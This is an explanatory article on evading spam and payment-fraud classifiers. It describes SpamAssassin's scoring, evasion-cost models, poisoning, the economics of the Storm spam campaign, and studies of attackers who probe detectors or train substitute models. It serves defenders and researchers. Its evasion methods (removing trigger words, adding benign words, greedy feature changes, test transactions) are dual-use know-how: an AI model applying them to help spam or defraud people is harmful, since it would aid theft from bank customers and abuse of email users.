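# Evading fraud and spam classifiers, and whether more diverse features make it costlier

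## How feature-based detectors work and what it means to evade one

A fraud or spam detector is a program that separates malicious cases from honest ones as they arrive. A case may be an email, a card payment or a newly opened account. Most detectors start by measuring properties of the case, called features, such as the age of the account or the presence of a certain phrase. The program combines the features into a single score and flags the case when the score reaches a fixed threshold. A flagged email goes to the spam folder, while a flagged payment may fail or wait for a human reviewer.

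Spammers and fraudsters can change many of these features. Evasion means changing a malicious case so that a detector already in use lets it pass. Designers of detectors often argue that evasion costs more when the features come from several different kinds of sources, because the attacker then has more kinds of information to fake. The argument is plausible, but it rests on testable assumptions about attackers' costs.

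### From a message to a score

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, makes a good example because anyone can read its workings. Justin Mason released it in 2001, and the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source software, runs the project today. The program puts each email through a long list of tests. When the developers refitted version 3.2.0, SpamAssassin had 660 of them. One test looks for the words "Dear Friend". Another looks up the sending machine in a public list of suspect addresses. Each test carries a number of points, and the score of an email is the sum of the points for the tests that match:

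score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if test i matches and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the number of points for that test. Most tests add points, but a few look for signs of legitimate mail and subtract them. An email counts as spam if its score reaches the threshold, which is 5 by default.

An imaginary advertisement matches four tests. Their points come from SpamAssassin's score file for an installation that runs every type of test.

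| What the test finds | Points |
|---|---|
| The text contains "Dear Friend" | 2.577 |
| The text offers a money-back guarantee | 1.232 |
| The sending machine is on a list, kept by the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, of addresses that should not send mail directly | 3.335 |
| A trained word filter puts the chance of spam between 60% and 80% | 1.5 |
| Total | 8.644 |

The filter flags this email, though none of the four tests would have been enough alone. The developers cap each fitted test at 5 points so that one match does not get a message flagged.

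The points come mostly from data. According to SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, about 15 volunteers sort roughly a million real emails by hand, and a perceptron (a very simple neural network) adjusts the points to keep errors on that mail low. The developers limit the points it can assign, and some of these limits exist because spammers can read the score file too. A test that looks for spam can never have a negative score, whatever the data suggest, because spammers would trigger it on purpose. For the same reason, SpamAssassin takes only 0.001 points off for a correct record in SPF, a system in which the owner of a domain publishes which machines may send its mail. According to a comment in the score file, a larger reward would soon lead more spammers to publish correct records. Certification by the email company Validity, which spammers cannot simply publish for themselves, takes off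 5 points.

The word filter in the table is a scoring system of its own. Filters of this type count how often each word occurs in known spam and in known honest mail, and combine the counts with Bayes' rule for updating probabilities, hence the name Bayesian filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, write the simplest version, naive Bayes, as another sum:

log [P(spam | x) / P(honest | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(honest)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | honest)]

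The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an email with features x is spam. The first term on the right is the odds before anyone has looked at the email, and each feature then adds or subtracts its share. With logarithms to base 10, a word ten times as common in spam as in honest mail adds 1, and a word ten times as common in honest mail takes 1 away. (The "naive" part is the pretence that, within spam or within honest mail, words turn up independently of one another.)

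A payment detector has the same parts but uses different features. Suppose a customer opens an account in the morning and tries four times in ten minutes to buy gift cards, using a phone that six other accounts have logged in from. Each of these facts raises the score, and if the score passes the threshold, the bank declines the payment or asks for a code. Many payment detectors replace the plain sum with decision trees or a neural network, so that the weight of one feature can depend on the others. For example, four attempts in ten minutes might add little to the score of a five-year-old account. These detectors still output a score, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

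### Five kinds of feature

Features can be grouped by where their information comes from. All but the last of the email examples here come from SpamAssassin, which scores messages one at a time and has little information about who writes to whom.

| Kind of feature | Example from email | Example from payments and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The text promises something is "100% guaranteed" | The wording of a sales listing |
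| Account | The sender's free webmail name ends in a digit | The age of the account |
| Network and infrastructure | The sending machine is on a blocklist | The payment comes from a data centre's address, where a home connection would be usual |
| Behaviour | The recipient list is in alphabetical order, a habit of bulk mailers | The number of payment attempts in the past hour |
| Links to other accounts | The recipient has written to this sender before | The number of accounts that share one card |

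A detector can have many features that are all of one kind. Two hundred tests for suspicious wording, for example, all depend on a message's content, so a spammer can evade most of them in an afternoon by rewriting the advertisement from scratch. Feature diversity therefore means using several kinds of features, regardless of how many there are of each kind.

SpamAssassin's home page, *The #1 Enterprise Open-Source Spam Filter*, states that a wide variety of tests makes it harder for spammers to find one aspect to work around. The project's measurements do show that network features help to catch spam. In a trial without network lookups, the filter flagged 48.3% of spam and 0.69% of honest mail (SpamAssassin's *stats set0*). In a trial with them, it flagged 86.1% of spam and 2.75% of honest mail (SpamAssassin's *stats-set1*). The trials used different collections of mail, so the gap is at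 best a rough guide to the effect of the lookups. Nobody in either trial was trying to evade the added tests, so the figures don't show how much harder those tests make evasion.

### Why the threshold is a compromise

A false positive is an honest case that the detector flags. Honest and malicious cases overlap in almost every feature, so a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest cases. Paul Graham reported in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that searching his own mail for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam with 1.2% false positives. He found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch, and stricter rules brought more false positives.

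The right threshold depends on whose mail is being filtered. SpamAssassin's developers call the default of 5 "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user. They advise internet providers to use 8 or 10, and anyone who deletes spam outright to do so only at scores of 15 or more. The imaginary advertisement above, which scored 8.644, would be marked as spam by a provider that set the threshold at 8 but not by one that set it at 10.

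According to Dalvi and colleagues, the detector should flag a case when the odds that it is malicious exceed the loss from flagging an honest case divided by the gain from flagging a malicious one. If losing one honest email is as bad as receiving 50 spams, the filter should flag an email only when the odds that it is spam exceed 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

SpamAssassin's developers use that weight of 50 in their own evaluations, counting each flagged honest email as 50 missed spams. One sample in their trial with network lookups held 52,045 spams, so the weighted error with no filter would be 52,045. The filter missed 6,964 spams and flagged 741 honest emails, for a weighted error of 6,964 + 50 × 741 = 44,014, which is only slightly better than no filter.

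The developers had aimed for about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate emails, but the trial produced one in 36. A higher threshold might not have helped much, because false positives scored 13.6 on average, well above the spam average of 10.8. Most likely, volunteers had mislabeled some spam as legitimate, or some legitimate bulk mail looks like spam on every test.

Payment fraud is rare, so a detector can flag far more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of honest payments. It stops 900 frauds but also interrupts 9,990 honest payments, about eleven for every fraud it catches. A bank that finds this intolerable has to raise the score at which it flags a payment, which lets an attacker's payments score higher without being caught.

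### Evasion, poisoning and drift

The advertisement that scored 8.644 could get past the unchanged filter with only a small edit to its wording, even though the filter uses more than one kind of feature. If the spammer deletes "Dear Friend" and the guarantee, the score falls to 4.835 and the email passes, even if the word filter's estimate does not change. If the spammer instead keeps the text and sends it from a machine that is on no blocklist, the score is 5.309 and the filter still flags the email.

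Poisoning attacks the detector's training data, the labelled examples from which it gets its points. In one version, the attacker sends spam stuffed with dictionaries of ordinary words. Recipients mark it as spam, the filter is trained on it, and ordinary words start to count against honest mail. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) forwarded to a mailing list the abstract of a study in which control of 1% of the training messages made the filter SpamBayes useless. Mason added that he had not seen spammers use this type of attack, so at that date it was a laboratory result.

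Drift is any change over time in the cases that reach a detector, whether or not attackers cause it. Honest customers cause much of it. In December they spend more, buy from shops they have never used and send parcels to other people's addresses, so a detector fitted on the summer's payments will flag more of them. These shoppers are not reacting to the detector, and their shopping will return to normal in January. Evasion also causes drift, but Dalvi and colleagues stress that this drift depends on the detector. Methods that only follow a moving average of the data don't account for that dependence.

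Operators have trouble telling the causes apart. SpamAssassin's newest rules and points flagged 86.1% of the spam in one set of mail, while its base rules without them flagged 36.4% of the same spam. Some of that gap may come from spammers who had learned to avoid the base rules, and some from new products and new mailing software. Some is probably just because the newer set has more tests. The totals don't show how much each contributed.

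### Where the subject came from

The first papers on Bayesian spam filtering came out in 1998. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham says they drew little interest because their results were weak, with the better of the two filters catching 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. His own essay of August 2002 made the method popular, and by December Graham (2002) reported that statistical filters routinely caught over 99% of current spam. He thought spammers could disguise everything except their content, since they have to deliver their message. They tried to disguise that too, and within months John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian mail sorter POPFile, was telling other developers in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) that spammers had noticed such programs and begun to respond.

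Graham-Cumming showed in 2004 that an attacker who learns which messages get through a filter can find particular words that get spam past it. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, by Wittel and Wu, described an attack the same year that needs no such feedback. They added random common English words to a short spam that SpamBayes recognised, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. SpamBayes accepted 943 of the variants with 100 added words as honest mail and was unsure about the other 57. It accepted none when the 100 words were drawn at random from a dictionary. A second statistical filter, CRM114, caught every variant in every trial. Critics pointed out that the test emails had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use, so the experiment mainly measured how well a filter resists the attack using content alone.

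In August of the same year, Dalvi and colleagues published the first formal treatment, which described detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary, with costs on both sides. They worked with spam but named fraud as a parallel case, in which offenders learn to avoid whatever gave them away before.

Detectors of this design are still in use. The SpamAssassin project released version 4.0.2 in August 2025, and the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu both package it. The program already combines a learned model with hand-written rules, since the word filter's result counts as one more test in the sum. Its plug-in system lets an operator add the result of a neural network or a language model in the same way, and a spammer would then have to keep the total under 5 with that model's points included.

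## What evasion costs an attacker and when it is worth paying

The spammer who got past SpamAssassin by deleting "Dear Friend" and a money-back guarantee paid almost nothing for it. Other disguises are dearer. A clean machine to send from costs rent, and an old account costs either months of waiting or the price of buying one. Evasion cost is the least an attacker must spend, in money, time or lost effect, to turn a flagged case into one that passes. For a flagged case x and a threshold T:

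evasion cost of x = the minimum of c(x, x′) over all x′ with score(x′) < T

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. If no possible change brings the score below T, the evasion cost is infinite.

In this invented example, a detector flags a message at 5 points, and one scam message matches four of the detector's features. The costs are in arbitrary units.

| What the detector finds | Points | Cost to remove |
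|---|---|---|
| Reused scam wording | 2 | 1 |
| Data-centre address | 1 | 2 |
| Link to a week-old domain | 2 | 4 |
| New account | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | |

The scammer must lower the score from 7 to 4 or less. No single change is enough, since the largest removes 2 points, but any two will do. New wording and a clean address together cost 3, which is the evasion cost of this message. Replacing the domain and the account would also work but would cost 12.

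### Putting a price on each change

The costs in the table simply add up. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave this assumption its standard form while studying how an attacker could find a cheap way past a filter by sending it test messages. They wrote the cost of a message x as

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the message the attacker would most like to send, |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ| is how far feature i has moved from it, and aᵢ is the price of moving that feature by one unit. For a spammer, xᵃ is the email with the best sales pitch, and each change makes it sell a little less. Deleting the name of the product hurts sales more than deleting most other words, so it has a larger aᵢ. A card thief who skips some purchases to avoid attention also pays a cost in this sense, because the takings are smaller. When every aᵢ is 1, the formula just counts the changes.

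Lowd and Meek show that if the score is a weighted sum and every feature can move by any amount, the cheapest way to evade the classifier is to change only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. In the table, wording gives 2 points per unit of cost, the address and the domain 0.5 each, and the account 0.25. If better wording could keep lowering the score at that rate, the scammer would spend 1.5 on wording and change nothing else. But the wording feature is either present or absent, so changing it removes only 2 points, and the scammer has to change a second feature.

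With yes-or-no features, the attacker has to search for the best combination of changes. Dalvi and colleagues point out that this is a form of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve in the worst case. That difficulty gives defenders little protection, because the researchers' approximate method took under five milliseconds per email in two of three spam tests and about half a second in the third.

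The linear formula assigns the same cost to every unit of change in a feature, whether up or down. Real costs are often uneven. An attacker can open a new account in minutes but can't age one by five years that quickly. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) lets the cost depend on the direction of the change and the starting point. In one example, a loan applicant pays a stranger with a perfect credit record to share it, at an illustrative price of $10,000 a deal. Each deal moves the applicant's score halfway to the maximum, so going from 0.9 to 0.95 costs as much as going from 0.5 to 0.75, though the second change is five times as large.

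### When the gain exceeds the cost

A cheap disguise may still not be worth buying. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues describe, the attacker changes a case only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU

where W(x, x′) is the cost of the cheapest change that works and ΔU is what the attacker gains when the case passes instead of being caught. The scam message above is worth disguising if getting it through brings more than 3. If it brings 2, the scammer leaves it alone. Leaving it alone doesn't mean keeping it back, though. In the model a caught message costs the attacker nothing, so it goes out unchanged and the filter catches it.

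Defenders can use the same model for a quick, rough test. They divide the points the attacker must remove by the attacker's gain. If no feature change removes that many points per unit of cost, evasion is not worthwhile. In the example, the attacker must remove 3 points and changing the best feature removes 2 per unit of cost, so the test rules out evasion for any gain below 1.5, though the actual threshold is 3.

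Dalvi and colleagues tried the game on 2,412 honest messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. Their simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost 1 point for each word added. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, losing 1 point per swap, the filter missed 408.

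They then built a filter designed to account for the attack. For each message that looks honest, it estimates the probability that the message is the lowest-cost disguise of some spam. That filter missed 93 of the 481 spam messages under the added-words attack and 164 under the synonym attack, with at most one false positive. These results somewhat overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker and the defender each knew the other's costs and the filter was designed for exactly the attack it faced.

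Over repeated rounds, the added-words game never settled. Words that the spammer added in one round stopped counting as evidence of legitimate email, so the spammer dropped them in the next. Once dropped, they began to count as evidence of legitimate email again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

Dalvi and colleagues gave every spam the same value, which is a poor description of fraud. A stolen card that buys $2,000 of goods is worth more trouble than one that buys $200. Kireev and colleagues therefore distinguish an attacker with a fixed budget for each case from an attacker who wants a profit on each case, where

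utility = gain − cost

and the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some minimum. The difference is large in their data on Twitter bots, where they took the number of followers as the gain and estimated costs from the prices of accounts on darknet markets. With up to $1,000 to spend on each account, the simulated attacker got 80% of correctly classified accounts past the detectors. When the cost of each disguise had to stay within the gain, the figure was 22%. Most of these accounts could be disguised, but only about a fifth were worth disguising.

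Kireev and colleagues studied payment fraud using a public set of about 600,000 transactions. The attacker could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20, and gained the amount of the payment if the attack succeeded. With a budget of $10, the attacker could change only the device type and email domain, for $0.30 in total. These changes evaded detection in 45% of cases, averaged over three kinds of model. Raising the budget to $30 allowed the attacker to change the card type too, but increased the success rate by only 11 percentage points. Successful attacks against the most vulnerable model made an average profit of $125.

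### Measuring evasion cost over many cases

Each malicious case a detector sees has its own evasion cost, and researchers combine these costs into a single number in different ways. The easiest is to average the number of features an attacker has to change, but this doesn't account for how much each change costs. In the scam example, the scammer always has to change two features, whether the total cost is 3 or 12.

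The minimal cost is a better measure, and researchers usually report its mean or median, but an average can hide large differences between messages. Suppose two detectors each flag ten messages. Every message costs 3 to disguise from the first detector, while eight cost 1 each and two cost 11 each to disguise from the second. The mean is 3 for both, but an attacker who can spend 2 per message gets nothing past the first detector and eight messages past the second.

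The share of cases that survive a given budget does not have this problem. For a budget B it is

S(B) = the probability that the evasion cost is greater than B

and plotting it for every B shows the whole spread. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which budgets are realistic.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, report both the median cost and the survival share. They worked with 11,055 websites described by 30 features, and trained four kinds of model to tell phishing sites from honest ones. One unit of cost stands for a change that the operator can make within a day, such as fixing suspicious links on the page, and four units stand for something that takes weeks, such as building up traffic. They chose this scale because phishing campaigns are short. By the figures they cite, half are over within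 21 hours and 95% within three days. (An operator who stocks up on domains months ahead can get around some of this.)

The median evasion cost was 2 for all four models. Depending on the model, 22% to 28% of the detected sites were still detected after an attacker used a budget of 2, and 2% or 3% after a budget of 4.

In another run, Allagan and colleagues kept only eight features, mostly about infrastructure, and assumed that an attacker could not make the infrastructure look fully legitimate in the time available. Against three of the four models, 17% to 19% of the phishing sites then could not evade detection at any budget up to 18. The median stayed at 2 because it covers only the sites that can evade detection, so it did not reflect this improvement.

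The right measure also depends on what the attacker wants. Kireev and colleagues trained detectors to resist any attack below a fixed budget, treating all cases as equally important. On home-loan applications, some of these detectors gave a profit-seeking attacker a higher return than undefended ones did. Training that gave the most valuable cases the most protection held up against both budget-limited and profit-seeking attackers.

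### Costs paid once and costs paid for every message

The example so far assumes the scammer sends one message. Most scammers send thousands, so it matters how long each purchase lasts. A new text costs 1 whether it goes to one person or to everyone. A clean address works until it lands on a blocklist, and an account works until the operator suspends it.

Suppose that in the running example the new wording lasts for the whole campaign, a clean address for 500 messages, an older domain for 10,000 and an aged account for 20. Each row of the table below shows one way to evade the detector and the total cost of using it to send 1, 1,000 or 100,000 messages.

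| Way past the detector | 1 message | 1,000 messages | 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording and clean addresses | 3 | 5 | 401 |
| New wording and older domains | 5 | 5 | 41 |
| New wording and aged accounts | 9 | 401 | 40,001 |

The cheapest way to send messages changes as a campaign grows from one message to 100,000. Domains become cheaper than addresses soon after the thousandth message, because one domain can replace twenty addresses. Accounts cost three times as much as addresses for a single message and a hundred times as much for a large campaign.

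For a campaign of N messages the sum is

profit = N × (g − v) − F

where g is the average gain per message, F the costs paid once, and v the repeated cost per message, which is the price of each address, domain or account divided by the number of messages it lasts for. One-off costs only set a minimum size for the campaign, since a scammer can always spread them over more messages. The repeated cost sets a limit that volume cannot get around. If each message brings in 0.01, an account that lasts 20 messages earns 0.2 and costs 8, and sending more messages only adds to the loss. This is also why the rule of Dalvi and colleagues needs the cost per message over the whole campaign when one purchase serves many messages.

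The operator can partly control which costs the scammer faces repeatedly. Reused wording scores 2 points only because it is already in the detector, so an operator who adds new scam texts every day makes the scammer pay for new wording every day.

Spammers seem to manage their recurring costs with some care. In *What Scale of Audience a Campaign can Reach in What Price*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues count suspended accounts as part of the price of a Twitter campaign. They studied a campaign that steered users towards services for buying or swapping followers. Some of its accounts, the "executors", mentioned large numbers of strangers, while others, the "controllers", mostly mentioned the executors. Two months later Twitter had suspended 581 of the 1,276 executors but only 30 of the 200 controllers. Other accounts often mentioned the controllers, which made the controllers look more legitimate.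 The researchers inferred the two roles from who mentioned whom, but the pattern fits a campaign that uses up its cheap accounts and shields the valuable ones.

### Does a higher cost deter attackers?

The best measurements of what spam earns are old. In spring 2008 researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and replaced the links in its messages with links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days they tracked nearly 350 million emails for an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. The site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to make purchases totaling $2,731.88.

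That is less than $8 in revenue per million emails. Anecdotal reports put the price of hiring a spammer at a little under $80 per million, so a customer paying that would have lost about 90% of the money. Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. The researchers suggested that Storm's owners were probably advertising for their own profit, using hijacked computers, and that their main expense was a few programmers. They estimated that the campaign brought in roughly $7,000 a day across the whole network, and thought the margins were thin enough for new defences to hurt.

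Storm's spam campaign earned about $8 per million emails, so even tiny repeated costs matter. Kireev and colleagues assume that a fresh email address costs an attacker about $0.20 in effort. At that rate of earnings, each address would have had to send about 25,000 emails to pay for itself. An email provider that made senders use a new address every few hundred messages would have made the campaign unprofitable. This estimate comes from one campaign with 28 buyers, and the Storm researchers warned against applying their conversion rates elsewhere.

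Storm's owners could replace blocked machines instead of giving up or disguising their messages. Of the machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blocklist at some point. Those not already listed when they began sending were typically added within an hour and a half. The owners replaced them. Storm also sent emails that tricked people into installing its software, which the researchers estimated could add 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day.

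Storm also didn't need to beat the best filters. None of the researchers' test messages reached a Hotmail inbox, but the same machines were sending spam to thousands of smaller mail domains, many of which seemed to have no effective filtering. When a failed attempt costs almost nothing, the attacker can accept being blocked by good filters and profit from the messages that get through elsewhere. A high evasion cost at one provider then protects that provider's users without reducing the amount of spam sent.

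Payment fraud is harder to make unprofitable by raising the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues found stolen cards at around $20 on US darknet markets and SIM cards at about $10, and on their payment data the average successful attack still made between $10 and $125, depending on the model. In their home-loan data the average was $400,000 to $600,000, because they counted the whole loan as the gain. An added cost of a dollar per case would have been far more than enough to end Storm's pharmacy business, but it would make little difference to a card thief. Only the card and SIM prices come from markets, and the researchers estimated the costs of changing an email address or a device themselves.

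None of this evidence measures deterrence directly. To do that, an operator would have to raise one of the attackers' costs, then count attacks on both its own service and its competitors'. The Storm and Twitter studies show how much money attackers had at stake and what they spent it on, which makes deterrence plausible for bulk spam but much less plausible for card fraud.

### Do real attackers work out the cheapest route?

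All these models assume an attacker who finds the cheapest change that works. Many people who defend real systems doubt that such attackers exist, and Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for this doubt in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Much academic research on evasion relies on a model's gradient, which shows what small changes to the features would lower the score fastest. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used a gradient.

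They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages and sent them to human analysts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the rest and found decades-old tricks that take little effort. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) overstates the finding by saying the 9,000 pages evaded the detector, since the detector had sent them for review.

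There is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions. It holds that the most practical attacks are simple changes made blind. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most applications of machine learning may have no immediate need for models hardened against adversarial attacks. That probably doesn't apply to spam and fraud detectors, which people attack every day for money.

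Attackers can compare costs without using gradients, so the absence of gradients in real attacks is weaker evidence against cost models than it looks. Lowd and Meek's attacker doesn't use them, and neither does the scammer in the running example, who only has to notice that rewriting a text is cheaper than ageing an account. Apruzzese and colleagues say that a real attacker picks the cheaper strategy and does not launch an attack that is too expensive, and they want researchers to put costs at the centre of their models.

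A clumsy attacker incurs more than the minimal cost of evading a detector, so a detector with a high minimal cost is safe from clumsy attackers too. If the minimal cost is low, a detector may still do well for years against people who have not found the easiest way to evade it, and its operator may wrongly conclude that it is strong.

Kireev and colleagues compared the minimum cost of evasion with the cost of a greedy search, which at each step makes the change that moves the score most per dollar. The greedy attacker paid the minimum in the median case and 1.8 times the minimum on average, with a few cases above 100 times. Allagan and colleagues limited their attacker to as few as 50 queries, which raised the share of surviving phishing sites by at most 8 percentage points at a budget of 2 units. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly assumes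 that attackers without gradients follow the same strategy but try changes at random and keep the best.

A more damaging part of the objection is that researchers usually measure an attack's cost in queries, which can leave out the labour involved. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. A criminal who pays for labour by the hour might prefer the third-placed team's attack.

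Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. He considers finding one example that gets through cheap by comparison. Building the tool is a one-off cost, so it matters least to the largest operations.

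Allagan and colleagues' results suggest that rough cost estimates may be good enough for some purposes. When they varied every cost at random by up to 20%, the median evasion cost stayed at 2. Doubling the cost of the low-cost changes doubled the median, while halving or doubling the cost of the infrastructure changes made no difference. But their attacker, like that of Kireev and colleagues, could query the detector and see its responses. A scammer who gets no such feedback has to find out some other way which messages arrived.

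## How attackers probe detectors and change what they see

A scammer's options for evading a detector depend on what the scammer knows about it. Some know only which of their messages arrived. Others also know which features the detector measures, and a few have the whole model, including its weights and threshold. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on card-fraud detectors, places the typical card thief between these extremes. The thief can find out how such systems build their features but not the weights, which change over time. The thief also lacks the card's history and so cannot work out the features that the bank computes by comparing the payment with that history.

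An attacker can learn about a detector by reading public information, sending it test cases, or training a substitute to practise on. Reading takes the least effort. SpamAssassin's points are public, so a spammer can score a draft without sending it and only has to guess the operator's threshold. For most commercial detectors, public sources reveal common features, such as the length of a web address, but not their weights.

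### Learning a detector from pass or fail

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek worked out how much an attacker can learn about a weighted-sum detector from its verdicts alone. The attacker starts with one message that passes and one that the filter flags, then changes the flagged message into the other, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last two versions differ in a single feature but get opposite verdicts, which shows whether that feature raises or lowers the score. Both are also likely to score close to the threshold, where a small change can flip the verdict.

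If the features are numbers, the attacker can now measure how much each one counts relative to the first. Suppose a detector flags a case when 2A + B is more than 10. The attacker doesn't know this formula but has found that a case with A = 3 and B = 4 only just passes. The attacker lowers A by 1 and raises B until the detector starts flagging again, just above B = 6. One unit of A therefore counts as much as two units of B. Each test can halve the range that contains the turning point, so ten tests narrow it about a thousandfold. The attacker learns only the ratios of the weights, but these are enough to find the feature that lowers the score most for the money or effort spent.

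Yes-or-no features are harder, because the attacker cannot move them gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given feature can ever change a verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. But a spammer can disguise a message without working out the whole detector. The spammer starts with a message that passes, undoes each change from the original spam that isn't needed, and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still passes. When no such step is left, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise, provided that every change counts equally.

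They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also produces a weighted sum but fits the weights directly to the spam-or-legitimate labels. The simulated spammer could change any of 23,000 dictionary words.

| Filter and words the spammer could change | Median changes needed | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 words | 23 | 261,000 |
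| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

The median disguise needed 11% to 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and the worst needed 50% more. But in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the spammer never found the first pair of messages and learned nothing. Lowd and Meek chose the method because it was easy to analyse, and they expected that a spammer with some knowledge of email could succeed with far fewer tests.

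The tests are a one-off cost, so they are worth paying for only if the campaign is large enough. A spammer who uses the result to get 10 million emails through can afford 100,000 tests. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests may cost too much.

### When every test is a real fraud

A card thief can test the bank's detector only by attempting fraud, and a failed attempt may get the card blocked. Lunghi and colleagues built an attack for this situation using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Their program started with no training data, set the features that a thief controls, such as the amount, and earned a reward when a payment passed.

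They ran it against a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and against a neural network. One experiment used artificial payments, and they either let the program set every feature or hid the features that summarise the customer's and the shop's history. The table shows the share of frauds that passed, counted from the first try.

| Detector and what the thief could set | First 300 tries | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
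|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, every feature | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest, history hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, every feature | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network, history hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% |

Without any attack, the random forest and the neural network performed equally well, each missing almost a fifth of the frauds. With the history hidden, 4,000 tries against the random forest succeeded only slightly more often than that, while nearly all tries against the neural network succeeded. Features that the thief could neither see nor set therefore protected the random forest but not the neural network. The difference was smaller on a public set of real card payments. When the thief could set only a quarter of the features, 64% to 69% of the first 4,000 frauds passed the random forest and 96% passed the neural network. The features in that set no longer have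 known meanings, so the researchers chose at random which ones the thief controlled.

Early failures make each successful fraud more expensive. If every try used up one stolen card, at the darknet price of about $20, a thief who could set every feature would pay about $133 per successful fraud over the first 300 tries against the random forest, and about $27 over the first 4,000. Against the neural network, each success would cost only $28 over the first 300 tries. These figures are somewhat low because the detectors stayed the same throughout. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a bank's update may make a pattern useless soon after a thief has found it.

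Payment records contain shorter and cruder probing. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper on modelling payment risk, examines 2,880 payment histories that people had annotated, some of them as evasion. Evasion dominated one cluster of 374 histories. When customers in that cluster changed something after a response from the system, they tried again at the same merchant 96% of the time, typically within five minutes. For most other histories, the typical gap was nearly a day. In one example, the user switched to a new card after the first rejection, then changed both card and device after the second, but kept the same internet address. Honest customers also switch cards immediately when one fails, and some of the legitimate histories looked much like evasion.

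### Practising on a substitute

An attacker who cannot risk many failures can test transactions on a substitute model before trying them on the real detector. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, simulated criminals who had already taken over a victim's online banking and could see about a month of past transfers. The criminals also had an older set of transfers from the same bank, which they used to train their own random forest. They scored each planned transfer with this model and dropped those it flagged.

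The researchers tested this against six detectors, including one that a bank was using. The customers' transfers were real, but no labelled frauds were available, so bank staff helped invent realistic ones for training. The detector flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, roughly as many as a bank has the staff to check. In the scenario below, the criminals planned five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 victims, and the bank used a random forest.

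| What the criminals knew | Attempted transfers that passed | Victims whose case the bank noticed | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | 62% | 68% | €8.1 million |
| The detector's training data | 59% | 66% | €6.3 million |
| How the detector computes its features | 65% | 66% | €8.3 million |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | €7.7 million |

Partial knowledge made almost no difference. With full knowledge, the criminals avoided detection on every transfer they made, but they had to drop 68% of their planned transfers to do so and took no more money overall. The 100% success rate leaves out that loss, which is part of the cost of evasion. Against a much weaker detector based on logistic regression, fully informed criminals could make almost every planned transfer and took €23.2 million of a possible €24 million.

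Across the six detectors and three scenarios, criminals who knew nothing about the detector got 54% to 100% of their transfers through. Carminati and colleagues still doubt that many criminals could use the method. Banks guard the kind of data it needs, and against the random forest the criminals had at most a one in three chance of completing a fraud against a victim undetected. Both datasets came from one banking group, so the experiment doesn't show whether a substitute trained on one bank's customers would work against another bank.

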